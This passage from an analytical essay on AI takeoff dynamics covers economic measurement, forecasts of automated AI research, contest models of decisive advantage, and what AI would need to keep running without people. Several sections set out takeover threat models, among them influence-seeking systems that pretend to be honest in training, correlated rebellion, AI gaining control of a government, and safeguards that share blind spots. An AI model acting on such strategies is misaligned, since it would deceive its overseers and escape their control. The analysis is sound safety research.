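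The result may not have been worth much, because people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and it did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. But even if it had been worth a billion dollars to the next generation of AI, accounts that valued the work at cost would have recorded only about $18,000.

### When half of everything becomes nearly free

Output statistics combine many different goods, and the way they do so limits what they can reveal. Suppose households spend half their money on things AI can make far more cheaply, such as software, design and legal advice, and half on things it hardly affects, such as housing and childcare. A basket of both costs $100. If the price of the first half falls by a factor of *k*, the basket costs 50 + 50/*k*, and $100 now buys

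100/(50 + 50/*k*) = 2*k*/(*k* + 1) baskets.

This never reaches 2, however large *k* becomes. Half the labour force used to produce the first half of the basket. AI now does that work, so those people move to housing and childcare and double the output there, after which no workers are left to move.

The ceiling depends on people wanting the two halves in fixed proportions. If they instead keep spending half their money on the cheap half, they buy *k* times as much of it, and a standard index of output rises by a factor of √*k*.

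| Fall in price of the first half (*k*) | Output if people want fixed proportions | Output if people spend half their money on each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.00 times | 100 times |

Food has been closer to the middle column. As it became much cheaper, people spent a smaller share of their income on it instead of eating ten times as much. Some AI services may be closer to the last column, so actual output would probably fall between the two.

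Limits on production can have a similar effect. In the growth model behind Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), an unlimited supply of thinking raises GDP only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed. More thinking can't replace the physical inputs to a house. Davidson noted that increasing the number of human-level AI systems from 100 billion to a trillion might therefore raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

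This difficulty mostly affects the later stages of a takeoff. A government would notice if output doubled within a few years. But in the middle column, output is only 10 per cent higher when AI makes half the basket 10,000 times cheaper than when it makes it ten times cheaper. A government could therefore see that something large had happened and still have little idea how capable AI had become.

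### Capability and impact

Davidson's report distinguishes two kinds of takeoff that output figures combine. Capabilities takeoff is the improvement of AI itself as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff is the growth of AI's effect on the world, which can happen at different speeds in the economy, military power and technology. Capabilities could improve quickly while regulation and caution held back the impact for decades. Impact could also grow faster than capabilities if more advanced AI takes less time to adopt. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect until misaligned AI suddenly and forcibly takes power.

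GDP tends to move with military strength and technological progress, and he used the time it takes annual growth to rise from 5 per cent to 20 per cent as one measure of impact takeoff. World growth had been about 3 per cent, so he treated 5 per cent as a noticeable change, provided it was not a rebound from a disaster or war. At 20 per cent, he expected people to be struggling to keep up. But he called economic measures lagging indicators and accepted that dangerous capabilities might exist long before there was any sign of them in the economy.

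His main measure of capabilities was the period mentioned in the first section, from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily do all of them. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. In 2023 his probabilities for the length of this period were:

- **Under three months:** about 10 per cent
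- **Under one year:** about 25 per cent
- **Under three years:** about 50 per cent
- **Under ten years:** about 80 per cent

He warned that these numbers were still changing. They also depended on how hard human-level AI is to build. His median guess was that training it with 2020 algorithms would take about 10³⁶ calculations, and he thought it unlikely to arrive by 2030. If 10³¹ calculations were enough, he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years at about 70 per cent.

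Davidson expected adoption to take much longer. He guessed that, if AI was aligned, it would take about ten years to go from doing 20 per cent of economic tasks in practice to doing more than 95 per cent. On his central estimates, which include a further year for AI to become clearly superhuman, superhuman systems would exist about four years after the 20 per cent mark, when people were still doing much of the world's work. Step 2 would therefore fail in its strong form, in which AI runs most of the economy before the most powerful systems arrive.

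People would probably still see AI become a huge industry before it could disempower humanity. Davidson gave only about a 15 per cent chance that AI would gain that ability before it was adding $3 trillion a year to the economy. That amount corresponds to about 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be capable of well over 60 per cent of them before it could disempower humanity. But $3 trillion is also about 3 per cent of world output, or roughly what the world economy adds in an ordinary year. If AI took five years to reach that level, it would raise growth by only a little over half a percentage point a year. People could not infer from the growth rate that AI was close to being able to take over.

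### After AI research is automated

Davidson's later work looks more closely at AI research, which he expected AI to automate before the rest of the economy. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated a company whose AI systems have replaced all its human researchers. The simulation holds computing power fixed, so all progress comes from better software, which in turn does more research. They measured progress in years at the average recent pace. The advance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, for example, counts as three years. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that the company would make more than three years of progress in under one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would make more than ten years of progress in that time.

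In the model, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the one before, where *r* measures the returns to research. Progress slows if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1, because better AI then speeds up research by more than enough to make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. The value of *p* falls when extra researchers get in one another's way or when research depends more on experiments than on thinking. Davidson and Houlden's median for *r* was 1.2. If we set *p* at 1 for illustration, each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the last.

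This acceleration is fairly gentle. Much of the predicted speed comes from the start, when, by their median estimate, replacing the human researchers makes software progress about eight times faster. They described the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and thought *r* could be from 0.4 to 3.6. They also assumed that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled the wider economy, where progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, they automated all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Within six years, the simulated economy reached a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite. No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the result is best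 read as a sign of strong acceleration.

Economic statistics could track much of the process that one paper describes in the wider economy, because it lasts for years and raises output throughout. They might miss the process that the other paper describes inside a company, which could be over in a year and need not involve selling anything.

### What the companies report, and what the economy shows

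Some AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic has also measured the share of its research and development (R&D) that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

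The gains from AI look smaller when the measure is closer to actual progress in AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) noted that the company's estimate for the overall speed-up of its R&D was "well short of" a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that the company still did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

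These figures can all be true. METR suggested several ways the amount of code could grow faster than its value. AI may need more lines to do the same job. It may speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that is worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code. Researchers may also be producing code because they enjoy it. Even if every researcher worked four times as fast, research would speed up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power.

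Researchers disagree about how much this last point matters. METR guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, which it thought could happen in the next year or so. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated around five times, and rejected Anthropic's claim that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain the company was then seeing.

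The wider economy has changed less. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found no large-scale job losses in overall employment data. A third of organisations expected AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, and almost half expected little or no change. Studies of particular tasks found gains of 14 to 15 per cent in customer support, 26 per cent in software development and 50 per cent in marketing output. The clearest change was among software developers aged 22 to 25, whose employment had fallen by nearly 20 per cent since 2024, though AI may not be the only cause.

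The contrast supports Kokotajlo's claim that AI can greatly change an important activity while the national figures barely move. It also fits Davidson's expectation that AI research would be automated early. Chan and colleagues gave three reasons why it would be: the work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own working methods better than anyone else's.

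But it is not evidence that AI progress has already become explosive. Chan and colleagues thought the productivity gains were probably getting close to the level needed for that but had not yet reached it. We also can't tell from the contrast why the rest of the economy is behind. Other industries may be slow to adopt systems that could already do much of their work, in which case output could rise for years even if AI stopped improving. Or the systems may be much better at coding than at most other jobs, in which case progress inside the AI companies could continue for some time with little effect elsewhere.

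The most useful statistics for early warning are probably those closest to AI itself. Kokotajlo thought AI companies' share prices were a significantly better guide than world output, though still not a great one. The pace of research inside the companies would be an even better guide, but Chan and colleagues warned that much of the necessary data exists only within the companies, and that AI could take over a substantial part of the research without outsiders seeing it.

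## Can smooth capability growth produce a sudden change in strategic position?

Strategic position depends on relative strength and on what everyone else does, so an AI company could make its systems ten times as capable and be no closer to dominating anyone if its rivals did the same. Its position can also change abruptly when capability has hardly changed. This depends largely on how much a small advantage in strength improves the odds of winning, which economists who study conflict describe with a formula.

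### When a small edge matters

Gordon Tullock used the formula to study rivals competing for government favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns are contests of the same kind. If one side has strength *x* and the other has strength *y*, the first side's chance of winning is

*p* = *x*ᵐ/(*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ).

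The exponent *m* represents how reliably the stronger side wins. The values in this table are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *m* for a contest over the whole world.

| Strength relative to the other side (*x*/*y*) | Chance of winning at *m* = 1 | At *m* = 8 | At *m* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 30% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 52% | 68% | 87% |
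| 1.2 | 55% | 81% | 97% |

When a side goes from 0.8 to 1.2 times its rival's strength, its chance of winning rises from 44 to 55 per cent if *m* is 1, and from 14 to 81 per cent if *m* is 8. Both curves are continuous. How sudden the change feels also depends on how fast relative strength changes. A side that gains 10 per cent a year on its rival takes a little over four years to go from 0.8 to 1.2, while one that gains 50 per cent a year takes one year.

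A change in alliances can shift the odds faster than research can. Suppose the strongest actor has a strength of 1 and its two rivals have 0.6 each. If the rivals fight together and *m* is 8, the leader has a 19 per cent chance of winning. If one rival stays neutral, the leader's chance of beating the other is 98 per cent, even though no actor has become more capable.

Hirshleifer also proposed a formula that bases the odds on the difference between the two sides' strengths instead of their ratio. He thought the ratio formula suited idealised battles on open ground with full information, while the difference formula suited contests in which the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted.

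The choice between the difference and ratio formulas matters in a takeoff because everyone's strength is growing at once. If two sides have strengths of 120 and 100, the difference formula gives the stronger side a 60 per cent chance of winning, using one of Hirshleifer's illustrative settings. If both sides then become ten times stronger, that chance rises to 98 per cent, whereas the ratio formula leaves the odds unchanged. Under the difference formula, a modest lead could therefore become decisive even while both sides grow at the same rate. But the calculation assumes that a unit of strength matters as much after the growth as before, which is doubtful when the weapons are changing.

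### How decisive would a contest over the world be?

Hirshleifer thought there was "an enormous gain" in going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more. Lanchester's equations, a standard model of combat, are the extreme case. The larger force, after an adjustment for fighting effectiveness, always wins, which is equivalent to an infinite *m*.

Records of real battles suggest that greater strength has a much less clear-cut effect. In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) found few attempts to estimate such formulas from data. One study they describe, by Rotte and Schmidt, used battles fought since 1600. On average, the attackers had a little over twice the defenders' strength. At that ratio, adding another force the size of the defenders' raised the attackers' chance of winning by only about 5 percentage points, while better leadership raised it by about 45.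 If the odds were otherwise near even, the 5-point gain corresponds to an *m* of roughly 0.5.

A war contains many battles, however, and luck tends to average out. Suppose a war consists of 101 battles in which *m* is 1, and the side that wins the most battles wins the war. A side with 1.2 times its enemy's strength wins each battle 55 per cent of the time but wins the war 82 per cent of the time. With 0.8 times the enemy's strength, it wins the war 13 per cent of the time. These odds are close to those of a single battle in which *m* is 8. This assumes that the battles are independent. If one hidden factor, such as a broken code, decided all of them, the war would be as unpredictable as a single battle.

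Early gains can also make later ones easier. Hirshleifer (2000) concluded in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* that this makes one side likely to dominate in the long run unless *m* is fairly low. In a contest over the whole world, the losers might have fewer places to retreat to and no outside power to rescue them, which would also tend to raise *m*.

Strength would also be less decisive if the weaker side could hide, prolong the fighting until the stronger side gave up, or threaten damage that no victory would be worth. Jia and Skaperdas describe versions of the formula that allow for stalemates and for an advantage to the defender. A defender's advantage raises the strength an attacker needs for an even chance, but unlike a low *m*, it doesn't make the odds change more gradually around that point. Suppose defenders win ten times as often as attackers when the two are equally strong. At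 *m* = 1, an attacker needs ten times the defender's strength to have an even chance, but at *m* = 8 it needs only a third more.

Sotala argued that if attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one crucial skill, such as biological warfare, could be enough for an AI to dominate. An attacker only has to succeed once, so defenders have to stop every attack. States avoid releasing engineered diseases partly because the diseases could spread back to their own people, but an AI has no body to infect. An AI that still needed human-run power plants would have reason to wait, but Sotala thought it might attack anyway if it expected humans to destroy it, even without being sure it could rebuild.

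### How long a lead would be enough?

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that even in a continuous takeoff, there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project or AI would gain the ability to take over the world. He assumed, following Christiano, that takeoff would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo first estimated how large a lead would be decisive. A chess player rated 400 Elo points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least that large an edge over the entire world of 30 years earlier. In his account, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, in that one new ship could have defeated all the old ones together. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times as fast,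 and a lead of 0.3 years, or under four months, when it is 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo suggested that the Germany of 1939 could have conquered the world of 1910. A reader objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel because the industry of 1910 could not have supplied enough, and Kokotajlo eventually allowed that the reader might be right. A lead in weapons may be worth little without a matching lead in the industries that supply them.

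The rest of Kokotajlo's argument concerned how a project could get so far ahead. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common in technology. He imagined projects that each make discoveries and choose which to publish. Every project can use published discoveries, but only the discoverer can use secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore progresses slightly faster than any other and pulls further ahead, even though the rest of the world combined discovers far more.

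He expected secrets to last long enough for this to matter. AI might speed up research by 10 to 100 times, but he saw no reason to think that leaks and spying would speed up nearly as much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own atomic bomb. A leading project also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it.

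In his scenario, the leading AI companies stop publishing, and one of them starts with a one-year lead that leaks and sales cut to six months. He thought research would be moving so fast by then that six months would equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals only 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach his 30-year mark only if research were at least 60 times as fast.

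Kokotajlo also considered whether everyone else might unite against the leader. He thought pooling AI research would be harder than organising a trade embargo, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. That is true by his definition, but it concedes a lot, because such an advantage is much less alarming when held by a coalition of many governments than by one company's misaligned AI.

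### Why Kokotajlo withdrew the argument

Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

He compared research projects to two identical cars joining a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches each point three seconds after the first. Research would work the same way if projects shared nothing. A rival that started three years behind would stay three years behind, while the leader built up more and more ideas that the rival lacked. A three-year lead would matter far more once research had sped up, as his original argument required.

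Real projects learn a lot from one another. Suppose 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research. In Kokotajlo's comparison, a strong wind now provides 90 per cent of the first car's acceleration and pushes the second car just as hard. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect is:

- **Before the speed-up:** Public research produces 90 ideas a year, and each project finds 10 more that it keeps secret. The leader has 300 ideas that the follower lacks. At 100 new ideas a year, the follower is three years behind.
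- **After research becomes ten times faster:** Each project gains 1,000 ideas a year. The leader is still 300 ideas ahead, but the follower can now gain that many in under four months.
- **If the follower then finds nothing of its own:** The leader pulls away by 100 ideas a year. After three years it is 600 ideas ahead. The follower could still cover that gap in eight months using public research alone.

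To be three years ahead at the new pace, the leader would need to be about 3,000 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small fraction of all progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He told a reader that the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. The more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to gain a decisive advantage.

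Another reader asked whether dominance should depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that this might make a better model. His argument still fails under that model, because in the example the leader is 300 ideas ahead both before and after the speed-up.

He still thought that the lead needed for dominance gets shorter as progress speeds up, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common. He also still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research, so he thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier periods of rapid change. And he still thought one company could probably gain such an advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

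The example partly supports this last claim. If the leader finds 30 per cent of its ideas itself and the follower again finds none, the gap after three years is 1,200 ideas, and the follower would need about 20 months to cover it. That is still less than three years, but the example leaves out compounding, in which a project that knows more also discovers more.

The share of a company's progress that comes from its own work could rise sharply if it automated its research before anyone else. Davidson and Houlden thought such a company would more likely than not make over three years of ordinary progress within a year. Suppose it begins six months ahead of a similar rival and then progresses at three times the old pace. Six months later, when the rival automates its own research, the leader is 18 months of ordinary progress ahead. At ten times the old pace, it would be five years ahead. As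 in the two-cars comparison, the rival is never more than six months behind in calendar time, but six months may now be long enough for the leader to use its advantage.

Christiano accepted part of the conclusion too. He agreed that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead of others in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated. He didn't expect this of smaller actors such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company gaining control of the US government, not going to war with it. In his scenario, the company's own AI systems would already control the company, which would then use lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks, all improved by AI.

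### Nuclear weapons and dominance

Even a major power with a large lead might not be able to dictate to a country with nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued this in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. By Winter-Levy's estimate, the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and US conventional forces are far superior. Yet the United States can't force Russian leaders to give way on anything they care about enough, because they can threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear war.

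This deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Lalwani described three ways a state could take this capability away from an opponent. It could destroy all the opponent's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliatory strike.

Submarines make the first of these very hard. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar almost completely. Searchers have to listen for them, but submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide without detecting each other. AI could help by combining data from thousands of sensors and picking out faint signals that people would miss. The other side could respond with jamming, decoys and recordings of submarine noise.

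An attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose an opponent has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is only 60 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance against each submarine.

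Missile launchers that move by road are more vulnerable. AI could search satellite images far faster than human analysts and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb. But a country can defend them cheaply by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster. Computer networks may be a better target than the weapons, because commanders in a bunker 700 metres underground still need a way to send orders.

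Nobody can test such an attack in advance, so a president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons on the basis of an AI system's calculation that the other side could not retaliate. Winter-Levy also pointed out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, and that it failed to win in Vietnam or against the Taliban despite overwhelming technological superiority.

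A fast takeoff weakens these arguments but does not refute them. Winter-Levy thought the outcome would depend on whether AI progress gave one state an advantage faster than others could adapt. If it did, some arsenals would be vulnerable for periods. Other states would see a rival filling the oceans with sensors or building a huge missile defence and could respond, but they might not notice a sudden improvement in how the rival analysed intelligence it was already collecting. He still expected the laws of physics to limit what AI could do, and armed forces to take much longer than AI companies to test new systems and change their plans.

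The case seems strong against the idea that a few months' lead would let one country rule the others. It is weaker against the idea that a misaligned AI could take over, because the AI might not need to defeat any country from outside. If a company's AI systems gained control of a government in the way Kokotajlo imagined, they would also control its nuclear weapons, which would then deter others from intervening.

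### When the other AI systems are nearly as strong

Barnett, who defined a continuous takeoff by comparing each system with past trends, never claimed that it would keep power evenly spread. He noted that rifles improved a little each decade, yet countries that could manufacture them still had a large advantage over countries that could not. In his account, continuity does imply that no new AI will be far stronger than the systems already in use. If one turned against people, it would face many others almost as capable, including the ones monitoring it. People could shut it down and learn from the mistake. Barnett thought such a failure would look more like a bad product launch, such as that of Windows Vista, than like world conquest.

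This protects people only if the other systems stay on their side. An AI that can't win alone has no reason to rebel alone, and can instead keep doing useful work, try to influence how the next systems turn out, and wait. If the usual way of training AI produces misaligned systems, most of the systems in use will eventually be misaligned, and people will no longer be able to rely on them to stop the first one that rebels.

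Companies might keep deploying such systems even if they suspected a problem, because each additional system would bring its owner a large profit and add only slightly to a danger that everyone would share. The danger could then grow steadily without any visible sign.

Under the contest formula, that could end abruptly. Suppose AI systems do all the fighting on both sides, and some fraction of their total strength stops serving people. If *m* is 8 and the fraction is 40 per cent, the rebels have a 4 per cent chance of winning. If the fraction is 60 per cent, they have a 96 per cent chance. Their odds can change this much even if all the systems are equally strong and none of them improves.

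Barnett answered that the first successful rebellion would probably come after some failed ones, and that people would learn from the failures. He added that he would count an AI that could hide its intentions indefinitely as having already succeeded. His answer is reasonable if AI systems vary in patience and skill, since the clumsy ones would act too early. It is less reassuring if they all judge the situation in much the same way.

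### Gradual automation and sudden failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a way that many systems might fail together. Christiano expected this kind of failure to be fast even if takeoff was gradual.

AI developers train systems by trying many variations and keeping the ones that score well. Some of the resulting systems may want influence for its own sake. Such a system would score well in training in order to be deployed and gain influence. If developers then gave more responsibility to systems that seemed honest and helpful, seeming that way would become its best way to gain more influence. Christiano didn't know how common these systems would be, but he thought it very plausible that they would appear by default. He also saw a reason for hope, since training might produce systems that mostly did the right thing before they were sophisticated enough to gain anything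 by pretending.

For a long time, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear, or an automated police system might start seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People would broadly understand the danger but disagree about its size, and reducing it might be expensive. Christiano feared that governments would not act without a clear warning, and if people were good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one.

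As more of the economy and government came to depend on AI systems, people would eventually be unable to recover if many of these systems failed together, an event Christiano called a correlated automation failure. From then on, an influence-seeking system would have more to gain from the chaos after a collapse than from cooperating. The incentive would change for all such systems at about the same time, so they could turn against people together without agreeing on a plan.

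He thought the failure would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would go wrong in response and make the crisis worse. That would put other systems in situations unlike any in their training, and more of them would fail. Frightened people would also make mistakes. Some of the early failures could be ordinary malfunctions, but by the end, the influence-seeking systems would be too capable for people to remove.

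This requires the failures to be correlated. Dung and Mai make a similar point about AI safety methods, which developers often combine so that one catches what another misses. Suppose each of five safeguards misses a dangerous system 10 per cent of the time. All five will miss it once in 100,000 times if their failures are independent, but once in ten if they have the same blind spot. An economy that ran on thousands of copies of a few AI models might be closer to the second case, however many companies used them.

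In a quieter version of the scenario, the armed forces and civil service become so automated that nobody notices when they stop obeying their leaders. A general gives an order and nothing happens. The government panics and tries to regain control, but it can only act through other automated systems, which may not obey either.

Kokotajlo later called a version of this scenario the most plausible route to disaster he could see, and described it as AI systems launching a coup to replace the existing order with one they prefer. By then he and Christiano disagreed less than their arguments over decisive advantage suggested, because neither of them thought disaster required one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

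Christiano found it hard to see how people could withstand such a failure without a deliberate and possibly very expensive effort to rely less on automated systems. He also expected any country that seriously slowed down to quickly fall behind the others economically and militarily.

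## What would AI systems need to keep running without people?

AI systems that stopped obeying people, as in Christiano's automation failure, would still run on electricity from power stations that people repair. Step 3 of the optimistic argument relies partly on this kind of dependence. How much this dependence protects people depends on what work the machines need and how long they can run without it.

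Cotra (2026) suggested in *Self-sufficient AI* that forecasters ask when there will be a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep copying itself indefinitely without people, instead of arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" has arrived.

The definition covers what has been built as well as what AI can do. If everyone died, an AI that knew how to run power stations through robots but didn't yet have the robots would need to build and place them before the grid failed. Cotra thought it might struggle to do so, but might also find some creative way out. The robots wouldn't have to be better than people. Planned Obsolescence places barely self-sufficient AI well before the point at which humans become worse than useless in every physical contest. Robots that took three times as long as a human crew to repair a turbine would be good enough if they could keep up with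 the breakdowns.

### Running, maintaining and growing

The most limited form of independence would be for an AI population to run for a while on equipment that people left behind. It would need electricity, cooling and enough working chips to last that long, but not a chip factory.

To keep running indefinitely without people, AI systems would have to replace everything that wears out. If they ran on a million chips and a tenth of them failed each year, they would need 100,000 new chips a year just to stay the same size. They would also need to replace the machines that make the chips, and the machines that make those machines. Maintenance therefore requires nearly all the industries that growth requires, although each can be smaller.

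A growing AI population would face problems that one of fixed size could postpone. Cotra pointed out that it would repeatedly run short of some source of power or raw material and have to find another. It might also have to cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids. She thought solving these problems would eventually require science well beyond what humans know.

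An AI could at first increase its numbers without making anything physical. Cotra mentioned more efficient code and smaller models, which would let more copies fit on the same chips, but she expected these gains to run out. The mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-reproducing machines in the 1940s and 1950s, warned that reproduction can look easy if the starting parts are already complicated. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) illustrates this with a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Similarly, an AI that copies itself onto a spare chip relies on somebody else having made the chip.

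### The work people do now

People do different work in each of the many layers of the AI production stack. The last column below is a rough judgement of how soon AI systems would be affected if that work stopped.

| Layer | What people do | How soon AI systems would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Deliver fuel, staff control rooms, overhaul turbines, repair lines and transformers | Hours to months, depending on the fuel |
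| Cooling | Treat water, change filters, replace pumps and fans | Minutes if a whole system fails, otherwise weeks or months |
| Data centres | Replace failed chips, cables and power supplies | Gradually |
| Chip factories | Adjust and repair machines, find out why chips are faulty | When too few of the old chips still work |
| Factory suppliers | Make the machines, lenses, gases, chemicals and spare parts | When the factories' stocks run out |
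| Mining and refining | Run and repair the mines, purify the metals and silicon | When stocks and scrap run out |
| Transport | Drive, load and repair vehicles, keep roads and ports open | As soon as something runs short in one place |

Repair appears in every row, and it may be the hardest of these jobs to automate. In Cotra and Lee, Lee guessed that machines already did most of the routine work in chip factories. The factories would still need people with very specific knowledge, even on the night shift, because machines sometimes break down.

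Cotra guessed that it currently takes tens of millions of people to sustain the world's AI systems, but said she didn't know the real number and wanted someone to work it out. A proper count would list what people and robots do at each stage of the whole stack, and how many workers, machines and power plants it takes to sustain millions of AI systems. She would then track over time how many people could die without affecting the AI systems.

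Counting the people AI depends on would be hard because the layers also serve the rest of the economy. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, said it seemed very hard to separate out the chips and energy that support AI. Suppose a copper mine employs 1,000 people and 1 per cent of its copper goes into data centres. One could say that AI depends on ten of the miners. But if the mine can't operate with fewer than 300 people, AI depends on 300. Adding up shares would give a much lower total than counting the people who would have to stay at work if AI were the only customer.

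Automation also doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of people needed. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a factory where robots would make other robots, which the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc had announced the year before as the first "unmanned" plant in the machinery industry. The company expected it to produce about $70 million of equipment in its first year with 100 supervisory staff, and $300 million five years later with 200. The number of workers would double even though output per worker would more than double. If AI companies build data centres faster than they automate the work behind them, the number of people AI depends on could rise while each AI system needs fewer.

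### Mines in Chile and cables in crawl spaces

Cotra asked Lee whether an AI population might soon get by with millions of robots and only a few thousand people to do odd jobs. Lee didn't think so. He pointed to jobs such as mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. He said a robot might do 99 per cent of such a job, but a person would still have to be there for the rest. If a needed material comes from one mine in Chile, he said, somebody has to be at that mine. He wasn't sure whether all this would take millions of people, or tens or hundreds of millions.

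On this view, the number of people AI needs depends more on the number of sites than on the amount of work. If the industry behind AI had 50,000 mines, plants, ports and repair depots, and each needed ten people for jobs that robots couldn't do, it would need 500,000 people, even if each worked only an hour a day. Remote control wouldn't help with tasks that someone has to do by hand on site, such as work in a crawl space.

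Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would take over the scattered jobs. She expected physical work to follow the same course as mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with specialised methods. Language models then learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, because developers had trained them on very broad material. A robot with similarly broad training could handle the odd jobs at a mine without anyone designing a machine for each one.

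The reply depends on large numbers of robots that can do unfamiliar work cheaply, and it is still unclear when those will exist. If they arrive, then by Lee's argument much could change at once. The last few workers at thousands of sites would be doing the same kind of work, so a robot that could replace them at one site could probably replace them at most of the others.

### Getting by with less

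AI systems wouldn't have to run the whole human economy to keep themselves running. They don't need food, clothes, schools or hospitals, so they could abandon most farms, shops and offices. Power stations that had supplied homes would have spare capacity, and empty buildings would contain motors, wire, batteries and simple chips that machines could salvage.

The AI population could also be smaller. If 1,000 chips were enough to plan and direct the rebuilding, and each used a kilowatt including cooling, they would need one megawatt. A solar farm rated at five megawatts could supply that on average, with batteries for nights and cloudy weather. Making new chips would take far more power, but the AI systems could do that later.

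AI systems could make older and simpler chips, which require fewer steps and less precise machinery. But older chips do less work for the same electricity. If they did a tenth as much, AI systems would need ten times the power or have to make do with a tenth of the computing. Robots could be cruder too. Lee thought cheap, reliable robots with poor hands might still be able to do most tasks, perhaps after someone had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

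It isn't obvious how far these savings would go, because some of the work doesn't shrink with the population. A chip factory needs a machine for each step whether it makes a thousand chips or a million. We can write the number of workers as

*L* = *F* + *vN*,

where *N* is the number of AI systems, *v* is the work each one adds, and *F* is the work needed to keep one of everything going. Suppose *L* is 20 million today. If *F* is 5 million, then getting rid of 99 per cent of the AI systems still leaves a need for 5.15 million workers. If *F* is half a million, the need falls to about 700,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a proper count should measure *F* separately.

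The large consumer economy also makes many industrial goods cheap, because factories make small motors and memory chips by the million for the cars and phones people buy. A small machine economy would lose that scale and might have to use more labour to make each part.

### Closure

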